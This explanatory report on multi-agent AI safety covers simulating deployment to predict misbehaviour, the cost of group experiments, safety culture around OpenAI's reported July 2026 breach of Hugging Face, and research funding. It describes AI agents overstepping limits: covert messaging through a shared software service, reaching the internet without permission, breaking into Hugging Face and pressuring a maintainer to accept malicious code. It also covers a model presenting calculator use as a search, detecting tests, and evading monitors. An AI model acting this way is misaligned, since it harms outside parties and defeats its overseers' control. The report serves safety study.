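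For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. A more traditional test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin toss. A set of difficult prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but it gives little information about how often ordinary users will see it happen.

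The predicted rates were usually fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might lead to an estimate of 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It did better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

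The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. They finalized the prediction before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their software after the release. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because it is easier to make a simulation more realistic than to foresee what users will ask.

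The simulation also partly avoided the small-town-dictator problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it did so for almost all conversations from traditional tests built mostly from artificial examples. A model that can't recognise a test is less able to behave well only for the test. But every model in the study was far too weak to take over, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it could.

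OpenAI has extended the method to agents, which is harder because an agent may use its tools hundreds of times. It replayed 120,000 records of its employees' use of coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original files and earlier tool responses, a model asked to distinguish real records from simulated ones did no better than chance.

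The method still has two limitations for studying groups. It can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and it changes only one participant while keeping everything the others said before the same. OpenAI published the method three weeks before its agents built their message board. A replay might have shown that one agent was willing to post there, but not that hundreds would copy each other once the board was busy. OpenAI would have had to run the agents together to predict that.

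For groups, researchers have so far warned about kinds of failure without giving rates. Anderson notes that Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might combine or collude to gain dangerous abilities, and that such cases followed within about a year. This supports the theory, though a long list of possible failures is likely to include some that happen. Observations have also led to experiments. Anthropic designed its experiment with conflicting orders after noticing similar behaviour in real use. A comparison as precise as OpenAI's would be harder for agents with different owners, because each company usually sees only its own side of the conversation.

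### What simulations add to game theory

Game theory can show that a group failure is possible, but usually in a much simpler world. Agrawal and colleagues specified what each of two advertising agents believed and gave each only three options, so they could prove that the agents would launch their campaigns without permission. Real agents could also email the manager, misread the budget or copy a third agent. Supporters of large multi-agent experiments argue that some important patterns appear only in large groups with details like these. Once a pattern appears in a simulation, theorists can try to prove when it occurs.

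Other fields already simulate interactions. Armies have used war games for more than a century, and epidemiologists simulate how a virus spreads from person to person. AI researchers have an advantage over both because they can run their simulations with the same systems that companies plan to deploy. Researchers could test the same population of agents under different rules for audits or negotiations and see which rules let one agent gain most of the power or favour agents that retaliate.

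The supporters also list reasons why this might not work. They worry most that results from short, simple laboratory runs may not generalise to society. Researchers may never be able to test some of the assumptions that connect the two, so the supporters expect the field to remain less rigorous than most sciences. Larger experiments should help, but the real world will also become more complicated as companies add more agents to it. However, agents work so much faster than people that they may spend most of their time dealing with each other, in which case a simulation would need to reproduce less of the outside world.

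Giving the agents internet access makes an experiment more realistic but also more dangerous. This trade-off was still hypothetical when the supporters described it. Since then, the OpenAI agents have attacked a real company from inside a test. According to Anderson, Mythos 5 also pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Single agents in realistic tests carry the same risk, though a group can find more ways to escape the test.

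Evaluation is a third difficulty. A few people can't read everything that hundreds of agents write, so they need AI systems to summarise and grade it. Those systems make mistakes, as the investigators of the July attack found, and may share the flaws of the agents they judge. The supporters hope that better methods for supervising AI work will also help with evaluation.

The last major obstacle is computing power. Researchers have only enough to try a few of the possible starting conditions, and must guess what would happen under the rest. AI companies can run their own models most efficiently, and may be the only organisations able to do the largest experiments.

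### What a reliable answer costs

The experiment in which three agents received conflicting orders shows how quickly agent time adds up. Its 120 four-hour runs took 120 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 agent-hours per model. But the runs can take place at the same time. Each one used four virtual machines, three for the agents and one for the program their orders concerned, so 480 machines could finish all 120 runs in about four hours.

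Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 118 of 120 runs, or 98%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 94% to 99.5%, so the agents might fail to make peace as often as once in 17 conflicts or as rarely as once in 200. The sample size in a group experiment is the number of groups, here 120, rather than the number of agents, here 360, because the three agents in each run affect each other.

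Suppose a company wants to show that such conflicts end badly less than once in a thousand times. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001, that probability falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000. The company would need 3,000 runs without a failure, or 36,000 agent-hours. If one run failed, the company would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

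The table compares this with other tests, assuming a single-prompt test takes ten seconds. The last row is a hypothetical repeat of the July incident in which 1,200 agents run for five days.

| Test | Agent-hours per run | Agent-hours for 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.003 | 8 |
| One agent for four hours | 4 | 12,000 |
| Three agents for four hours | 12 | 36,000 |
| 1,200 agents for five days | 144,000 | 432 million |

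The three-agent test costs over 4,000 times as much as the single-prompt test, mostly because it lasts four hours instead of ten seconds. That is 1,440 times as long, while having three agents only triples the cost. Studying a single system on long tasks therefore costs almost as much as studying a small group. Groups become far more expensive only when they are large, and nobody could repeat the July incident thousands of times.

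Varying the conditions multiplies the number of agent-hours again. Ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether the agents have a private channel or run the same model, give 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 120 times with three agents would take about 1.5 million agent-hours.

Researchers could make multi-agent experiments shorter or smaller in several ways. They could stop a run once the agents settle, which happened within two hours in most runs with the newer Claude models. They could use OpenAI's replay method to start each run when the agents discover each other. They could also test pairs first, since Tan and colleagues found that pairs of copies predicted the behaviour of groups of up to 16 quite well.

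Researchers can save the most agent time by asking what makes conflict more or less likely. Suppose a new rule for resolving disputes raises the share of truces from 50% to 80%. About 40 runs with the rule and 40 without it would usually be enough to detect the improvement, and they would take less than 1,000 agent-hours in total. Small groups are therefore practical for this kind of comparison, but they are a poor way to show that a rare disaster won't happen, as are long tests of a single agent. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean a thousand failures a day if agents had a million such conflicts daily.

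## How much depends on the safety culture of the organisations involved?

Tests and monitors protect people only if someone acts on the results. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI that agents were probing its research network. Staff investigated and let the test continue. How staff respond to such warnings depends partly on *safety culture*, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals.

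### Where the idea comes from

Nuclear safety advisers popularised the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but researchers had already begun to study why organisations have accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of such a system affect each other in ways nobody planned, and the system is also *tightly coupled*, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant fits this description, whereas a university is complicated but loosely coupled, so a mix-up over rooms rarely spreads. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact.

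OpenAI's test environment had this problem. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but many of them shared a login for Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had set it up partly so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet. The agents used it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, which makes this an example of non-composition in a machine. Leveson looks for missing controls at every level, from the equipment up to managers and regulators. Each level directs the one below and needs accurate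 reports back. Managers with an outdated picture of the system can make dangerous decisions that seem sensible to them.

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe asked why some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, have so few accidents given the dangers they face, and they attributed this to five habits.

| Habit | What it means | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
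| Preoccupation with failure | Treating small failures as signs of larger ones | An engineer reports that two isolated agents exchanged a note, although nothing broke |
| Reluctance to simplify | Not settling for the first explanation | After an outage, staff fix the software flaw and also ask what the agents were doing |
| Sensitivity to operations | Knowing what is happening right now | Somebody watches how agents behave during a test, not just how they score |
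| Commitment to resilience | Preparing to contain failures that get past the precautions | Staff can stop every copy of a model within minutes |
| Deference to expertise | Letting the people who know most decide, whatever their rank | An engineer on night duty can halt a test that executives want finished |

Perrow doubted that good habits could make up for a dangerous design. On that view, OpenAI needed to remove the shared service, Artifactory, more than it needed alert staff. It eventually removed Artifactory from this environment, but somebody first had to notice the danger and have the authority to act.

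### A contributing factor

Hendrycks and Woodside brought these ideas into AI safety with *Pragmatic AI Safety* in 2022. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* a year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside listed organisational risk as one of four main dangers, alongside malicious use, AI races and rogue AI. They argued that an AI company could cause a catastrophe by accident even if it had no rivals and nobody meant any harm.

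Safety culture is treated here as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, meaning the one fault that started an accident. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA found such a fault, a rubber seal that had stiffened in the cold, and redesigned the joint. In 2003 it lost Columbia after a piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing. Investigators concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with that accident as the foam did. Engineers had grown used to damage that the design did not allow for, as they had before Challenger.

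Safety culture matters because it affects many other conditions at once, although it doesn't determine on its own whether an accident happens. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past four safeguards, and each independently misses a tenth of such actions, so one in 10,000 gets through. Now suppose that in 1% of tests a deadline leads managers to switch off three of the four. In those tests one dangerous action in ten gets through, which raises the overall rate to about one in 900. Most of the risk then comes from the managers' decision, so improving any one of the three safeguards they switch off would hardly help.

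### One organisation or many

If one project gains a decisive lead, its safety culture matters far more than anyone else's. Its most dangerous system may be one it never sells. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so customers had no chance to find its faults. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover such a model. Someone who expects a single superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to care who in the leading project can stop a test.

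With many developers, the least careful one can dominate the risk. Suppose 20 companies run powerful agents, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident is about 18%. If one company is careless and has a 20% chance, the total rises to 34%. Halving the risk at the other 19 would lower the total only to 27%, while raising the careless company to the standard of the rest would return it to 18%.

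Companies also share services, so one company's lapse can become another's problem. The OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face with passwords and access keys that its users had left exposed on the internet. They worked partly from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. The involvement of other organisations also helped the defence, because no outsider would have been there to notice an attack on OpenAI alone. Hugging Face detected the attack, shut the agents out and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The two companies linked the attack to those agents by comparing stolen credentials.

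### What OpenAI knew before the attack

Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns before the agents did anything unusual. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that such concerns predated the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new precautions followed, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

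OpenAI's own reports supply most of the later chronology.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Apparently did not tell the leaders responsible for security incidents |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and staff traced this to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
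| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt the service, removed the shared login and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and found the connection |

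Fifty-four days passed between the first sighting in late May and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The full technical report from the same day uses "could" instead of "should".

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI recognised the first message board when it removed it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on a conference talk by the company, reported that OpenAI "cleared the message board" and believed it had fixed the problem, which sounds as if the company found the board and deliberately shut it down. In its later reports, however, OpenAI describes the loss of the messages as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory to repair the break-in.

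Some employees knew about the board by then. The OpenAI technical report states that the staff who investigated the June alert had linked it to a test in which agents used Artifactory "as an improvised message board". But it also states that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of the July response. WIRED reported that the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, similarly wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Most likely, then, the leaders responsible for the July repairs had not recognised the board, and nobody set out to remove it.

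The outside investigation does not confirm or contradict this. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the repairs, in which an agent came across the board on 26 June, so the board did exist. They relied on OpenAI's word that the repairs erased it, and their assignment did not cover how the company had handled the earlier warnings. It is also unclear whether anyone who investigated in June worked on the July repairs.

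This is close to what Leveson's approach would predict. The people in charge had an outdated picture of the system because information from below had not reached them. They thought the problem was a software flaw and fixed it, but the agents soon had another board.

### Which monitoring was off

Anderson's statement that OpenAI deliberately disabled monitoring during the tests is only partly right. OpenAI did turn off the classifiers that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, which it couldn't have done if the classifiers had blocked their attempts.

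OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning. These covered many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it had not extended them to these tests. Its security tools for detecting intruders raised the alerts in June and July.

Turning off the classifiers was defensible, but it made the other safeguards more important. OpenAI nevertheless supervised the models that hacked most persistently less than it supervised its coding assistants. WIRED found the company's report unclear about why these gaps existed.

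OpenAI calculates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It improved those monitors after studying this incident, so the ones it had in early July might have done worse. A warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the test continue even though they had correctly identified the message board.

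### What changed afterwards

OpenAI reacted much more strongly once it understood what had happened. It announced its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It also paused part of the training of models meant for release, moved staff to safety work and let in the outside investigators. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that no US law required the company to publish so much detail.

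The most important change may be the new rule for the most severe alerts, which requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, a test seems to have continued unless somebody had a good enough reason to stop it.

A rule that makes pausing the default matters because the person who decides whether to stop a test may not suffer the damage if it goes wrong. Suppose that stopping a test costs $200,000 in delays, and that a break-in would do $20 million of damage. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. But if nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other companies, someone who counts only their own company's losses will wait until the chance is above 10%. An engineer who expects blame for a late release, and none for a break-in that might never happen, will wait for an even higher chance. The rule takes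 some of this pressure off the engineer.

Other events suggest a less open culture. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI refused to answer when two members of Congress asked whether it knew of similar incidents. Another case, in which its agents had hijacked a German wiki, later became public. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, and he says OpenAI gave his communication with them as the reason for firing him (Forlini, 2026).

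OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says all three fired employees repeatedly broke rules on sensitive information, and that their violations went beyond the work with outsiders. OpenAI has not published the details, so the public can't tell who is right. The firings could damage the culture either way, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer to say nothing. The three former employees wrote that this was already happening.

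Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that official inquiries will concentrate on the models and overlook what managers decided. The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating. Talk of culture can obscure responsibility in the same way, because a finding that the culture was poor is vaguer than a finding that particular executives read a warning and put the release date ahead of it.

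### Objections and replies

Competition may put careful companies at a disadvantage. If one developer delays a model by two months to improve its monitoring, customers can go to a careless rival, which then has more money and influence. The executives' reply to the two employees fits this account, as does the July appeal for a coordinated slowdown. Nearly 1,400 people at technology companies signed the appeal, including the head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are among the people with the most power to slow down alone.

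One reply is that carelessness can also slow a company down. The attack forced OpenAI to pause training and rebuild much of its research infrastructure, and stopping one test in June would have been far less disruptive. But a careless company may not be caught, and GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI delayed, was level with its best competitors by October. A better reply is that governments can impose the same burdens on every company. The EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. This reply is weaker for now because the rules may not cover unreleased models.

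Competition also makes it hard to blame one company's culture. According to WIRED, models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot were involved in similar episodes. Platformer reported that Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that no laboratory has a robust solution and that he would act as if the attack "had happened to us". His response is an example of what Weick and Sutcliffe call preoccupation with failure. It also implies that good habits would not have been enough, since nobody yet knows how to train the behaviour out reliably.

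A second objection is that these methods come from industries that could recover from their accidents. Airlines became safe by investigating thousands of crashes and near misses, but if the first critical try with a superintelligence failed, nobody could investigate it. Defenders can answer that people who run aircraft carriers and nuclear plants cannot rely on learning from disasters either, so they study small failures. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and companies can learn from it as airlines do from near misses. Learning from small failures works only as long as they come before the large one and resemble it.

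Safety culture would affect whether a company takes the risk of building or running a much more capable system. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. A company that let an earlier test continue because nobody had proved it dangerous might approve the more capable system for the same reason.

### Can anyone measure it?

People also object that safety culture is too vague to measure, and that critics discover a bad one only after an accident. Hindsight does make the warnings of May and June stand out from the other alerts OpenAI's staff received, and the company has not published how many there were.

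The closest thing to a regular measurement of safety culture is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. For the summer 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire for the companies. Independent experts then graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

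The index measures policies better than habits. In 2025 OpenAI was the only company it covered that had published its full whistleblowing policy, but this did not ensure that executives would act on warnings. Hospitals measure habits more directly by anonymously asking staff whether they feel free to question decisions by people with more authority. An outside body could ask employees of AI companies the same question, though those who fear for their jobs may not trust a promise of anonymity.

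An organisation's behaviour is harder to fake than its written policies. An auditor could record how long a warning takes to reach someone with the power to stop a test, and how often that person stops it. Real emergencies are rare, so the auditor could also stage harmless ones, for example by planting a message from one supposedly isolated agent to another. If staff responded within 30 minutes in all 59 of 59 unannounced drills, the auditor could be 95% confident that they would fail to do so in fewer than one in twenty such drills. The drills would have to be hard to recognise, because people who suspect a test may behave better than usual, as AI models do.

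## How should research effort be divided?

Most AI safety research today studies single models that already exist, rather than a superintelligence or a group of agents. For its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the consultancy Arb Research collected about 800 links to work from the year to November 2025 and sorted them by research agenda.

| Kind of work | Papers listed | Approximate share of links |
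|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling models through their behaviour | 222 | 28% |
| Looking inside models | 202 | 25% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Several AI systems, or people with different values | 62 | 8% |
| Safe designs, and using AI to do safety work | 38 | 5% |

Much of the remaining quarter tests what models can do and how they behave. Theory comes closest to research on an idealised superintelligence. Of the 62 papers on several systems or differing values, 38 are mainly about whose values AI should follow, or what researchers should align besides a single model. The other 24, only about 3% of the links, offer theory or tools for interacting AI systems. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 25 people work full time on those two topics, compared with more than 500 who adjust the behaviour of trained models.

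These figures may understate the amount of multi-agent research. Arb Research found many of the papers by searching for "alignment", a word that economists and security researchers who study groups of agents may not use. The count also ends before most of the 2026 experiments.

### Agendas for single systems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harm that would affect humanity as a whole. The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work, and leaves to later research the dangers that only a superintelligence would pose.

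Shah and colleagues can postpone those dangers because they assume that AI will not make large jumps in ability without large increases in computing power and research. If so, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few. They also think that powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that engineers could quickly add to current training. They concede that a single jump from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would probably expose some major problem nobody had foreseen.

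In the single-system agenda, the first defence against a misaligned model is better training. People will struggle to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do, so they would use AI to help find that system's mistakes. The second defence assumes that training has failed, so developers would limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. Both defences may involve one AI system checking another, so collusion between systems is a problem even for this agenda.

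Shah and colleagues exclude what they call structural risks, which are harms that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safeguards. The pricing agents that settle on a monopoly price are an example. The attack on Hugging Face would instead count as misalignment if better training of OpenAI's research model would have prevented it. They exclude structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that one developer can't create. This is a reason for someone else to study these risks, and Google DeepMind has since helped to fund that work.

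Some interpretability researchers break a model's internal activity into features that stand for recognisable concepts, and others trace how the features combine to produce an answer. One practical aim is to build a lie detector. If a coding model reports that all its tests passed, the detector would look for internal signs that the model represents that claim as false. A company could run the detector on every copy of the model, but the detector would probably find nothing wrong if each copy had honestly completed a harmless-looking piece of a harmful task.

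### Four layers of defence for many agents

In a recent paper, Tomašev and colleagues say that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, and they want more alignment research to focus on the markets in which agents deal with each other. The paper proposes four layers of defence, which work best if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Sébastien Krier worked on both this paper and Google DeepMind's single-system approach.

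*Market design* makes harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent might fill a shared database with summaries that repeat what is already there. Each summary earns the agent half a cent but costs the other users two cents in slower and less accurate searches. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the similarity between a new entry and existing ones. If the fee is two cents times the redundant share, the agent pays 1.9 cents to post an entry that is 95% redundant, which is more than the half cent it earns. The fee for an entry that is 10% redundant is only 0.2 cents.

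The fee requires a reliable way to measure redundancy. An agent might reword old material until it looks new, and a second copy is sometimes useful, for example when it confirms a surprising result. A flat charge is simpler. At a hundredth of a cent per request, the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue with 2.4 million requests would have paid $240.

For more serious misconduct, an agent could post a bond before taking on a risky task and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating would earn $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in twenty, the bond must exceed $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

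*Baseline agent safety* sets conditions that each agent must meet before it enters the market. One condition is that authorised people can stop it. If a purchasing agent hands work to three others, and one of these starts two more, switching off the purchasing agent leaves five agents spending its owner's money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task, so that one command can stop them all. They also want a safe way to restart the work if the alarm was false. Agents must also be individually aligned, so this multi-agent agenda depends on single-system research.

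*Monitoring and oversight* is meant to detect dangers that no entry test would reveal. Monitoring software could represent the market as a graph, with agents as points and their exchanges as lines. If 40 agents out of 10,000 started sending most of their work to each other, acquired more computing power and suddenly solved problems that everyone else had failed to solve, the software would alert a human overseer. Agents may be copied or deleted, so the software must also recognise a cluster whose members keep changing. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the alarm thresholds secret, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

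*Regulation* makes people outside the market responsible for what happens in it. One mechanism is insurance. If a company's agents have a 2% chance per year of causing $5 million of damage, an insurer must charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the expected loss. Better monitoring that halved the risk could lower the premium by $50,000, so the company would gain if the monitoring cost less than that. This works only if courts can decide who is liable when many agents contributed to the harm. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity. Insurers also have few past losses to estimate the risk from, and none could pay for a catastrophe that ruined the whole economy.

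The layers share some weaknesses. Each agent needs a permanent identity, tied to a legal owner, so that the market can bill it, the monitor can follow it and the insurer can set a premium. Anyone who could forge identities would weaken several layers at once. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central infrastructure that enforces the rules.

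"Distributional AGI Safety" suggests that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one system. This assumes that the transactions take place where regulators are looking, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a service for installing software. Preventing this would require the market where agents trade to be well insulated, but complete insulation would also stop them from doing useful work in the outside world.

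### What companies and governments can do now

A whole market designed for agents does not exist yet, so companies also need measures for the agents they already run. After a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on research priorities and ten principles for managing such agents. The sixth principle, multi-agent stability, means that a system should withstand failures that arise from interactions between agents. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. Companies that use the agents should test them together, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests.

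One way to apply the principle is to limit delegation, as Anthropic does in one of its products for managing agents. If each agent can start five others, two levels of delegation below the first agent allow at most 31 agents in total, while five levels allow up to 3,906. Such a limit restricts how far a mistake can spread, though it won't make the agents behave well. The Singapore group considers multi-agent stability one of its newest principles, and multi-agent security still has many open problems.

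How much a company can do alone depends on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, distinguishes three tiers of governance.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | An insurer's agents process claims together | The insurer, which controls every agent |
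| Federated | Agents from several companies trade on a marketplace with agreed rules | Each company for its own agents, and the marketplace for the shared rules |
| Open | Agents meet strangers' agents on the public internet | Each company for itself, and anyone who builds shared standards or infrastructure |

A company can move to another tier without noticing. A shop might assume it controls the whole system when it builds a refund agent for human customers. If customers start sending their own agents to ask for refunds, the shop has to deal with agents that someone else built. Reid and colleagues add that threats that restrain people may not work on agents. A shop can dismiss a dishonest employee, but the owner of a dishonest agent may be able to start a new copy under another name.

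The framework also suggests that outside researchers are most needed in open environments, where no single company can see or fix the whole population of agents. An insurer that controls all its agents, by contrast, has the access and usually the motive to test them together.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, follows this reasoning in its 2026 call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which covers populations of agents with different owners. The organisation is seeking realistic test environments, studies of how groups fail, stronger identity and reputation systems, and methods for overseeing agents in use. The test environments have priority because researchers need them to compare results in the other three areas. Schmidt Sciences won't fund work on single agents, simple games that researchers can't extend to realistic agents, or solutions that need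 one operator in charge of all the agents.

The last exclusion rules out some obvious remedies for an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI controlled all the agents and could have stopped them. This makes sense if companies will develop such remedies themselves. But Hugging Face suffered part of the damage, so OpenAI's incentive to prevent it was weaker than it should have been.

Some of the work Schmidt Sciences wants to fund belongs to *cooperative AI*, the study of how AI systems can reach and keep agreements that benefit everyone involved. One topic is conditional commitments. For example, fifty companies caught in Critch's Production Web could each leave the decision about keeping people in charge to a small program that the others can inspect. The program would keep people in charge as long as at least 45 of the other 49 companies did the same, so no company would have to risk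 going first.

Sellers could use the same kind of program to hold a price at the monopoly level. Schmidt Sciences therefore excludes projects whose main effect is to make agents better at cooperating, unless the projects have a clear safety purpose. Researchers must also measure the effect on a whole group, because an agent that cooperates well with one partner may harm everyone else.

### Where the money goes

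Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation are also backing the Schmidt Sciences call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total at up to $10 million and says the funding is needed because most safety evaluations test models in isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* acknowledges that most teams of agents still work for a single owner, so the fund is partly preparation for interactions between agents with different owners, which have only begun to appear. Applications closed in August, and the organisers planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

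The grants are fairly small for work that may require thousands of hours of agent time. According to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, each project can receive up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the award type. The fund could pay for 33 projects at the lower limit or 10 at the higher.

Schmidt Sciences also runs a programme on the science of trustworthy AI, whose first aim is to explain and forecast misalignment in frontier AI systems. Its larger grants range from $1 million to more than $5 million, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The multi-agent grants have a maximum of $1 million.

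Two other funds show a similar pattern. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round of a British-led programme was worth about $36 million, more than three times the size of the multi-agent fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. One is developing oversight for networks of agents, and others work on dangers such as scheming by a single agent or AI-designed biological threats.

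Outside grants are only part of total spending, because AI companies pay most of the people who adjust trained models. If each of those 500 people costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, together they cost $150 million. Companies don't publish comparable figures for multi-agent safety, so nobody can calculate its share of total spending.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) calls for investing as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the alignment of individual models. Bariach and Law compare agents to 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish. If nothing changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential. The fishing example explains why that training may not be enough, but it doesn't explain why the two kinds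 of work deserve equal effort.

### Diversifying and specialising

In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that the field should spread its effort across several lines of research, as investors spread their money when they can't tell which company will succeed. Researchers don't have to settle whether takeoff will be fast or slow before they begin, because different teams can prepare for each possibility. A problem may also become harder to fix the longer people neglect it.

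Their strongest argument is that safety often requires several things to go right together, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that in a world of many agents, there is an 80% chance that the agents are individually safe and a 20% chance that a group of safe agents stays safe. The chance of both is 16%. Raising the first figure to 90% would increase this to 18%, while raising the second to 30% would increase it to 24%. The same ten-point improvement does more good where the field is weakest, although it may also be harder to achieve there.

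Hendrycks and Woodside used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as an example of the harm done by poor diversification. In 2022 they thought that safety researchers had spent far too much effort on it and too little on the rest of deep learning. However, Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of today's agents to reinforcement learning, so the early work may prove more useful than it seemed in 2022. This suggests that even a well-argued judgement about which research is outdated can turn out to be wrong within a few years, which is a reason to diversify.

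The field can diversify even if each researcher specialises. Someone who divides every week between interpretability and game theory may never become good enough at either to discover anything. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advise individuals to specialise. But they warn that if researchers all have similar opinions and each independently chooses the most important topic, most of them will choose the same one.

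Organisations also have reasons to specialise. AI companies can study the training of their own models in ways that outsiders can't. Independent institutes may be better placed to study agents from rival companies, because those companies might not share data with each other.

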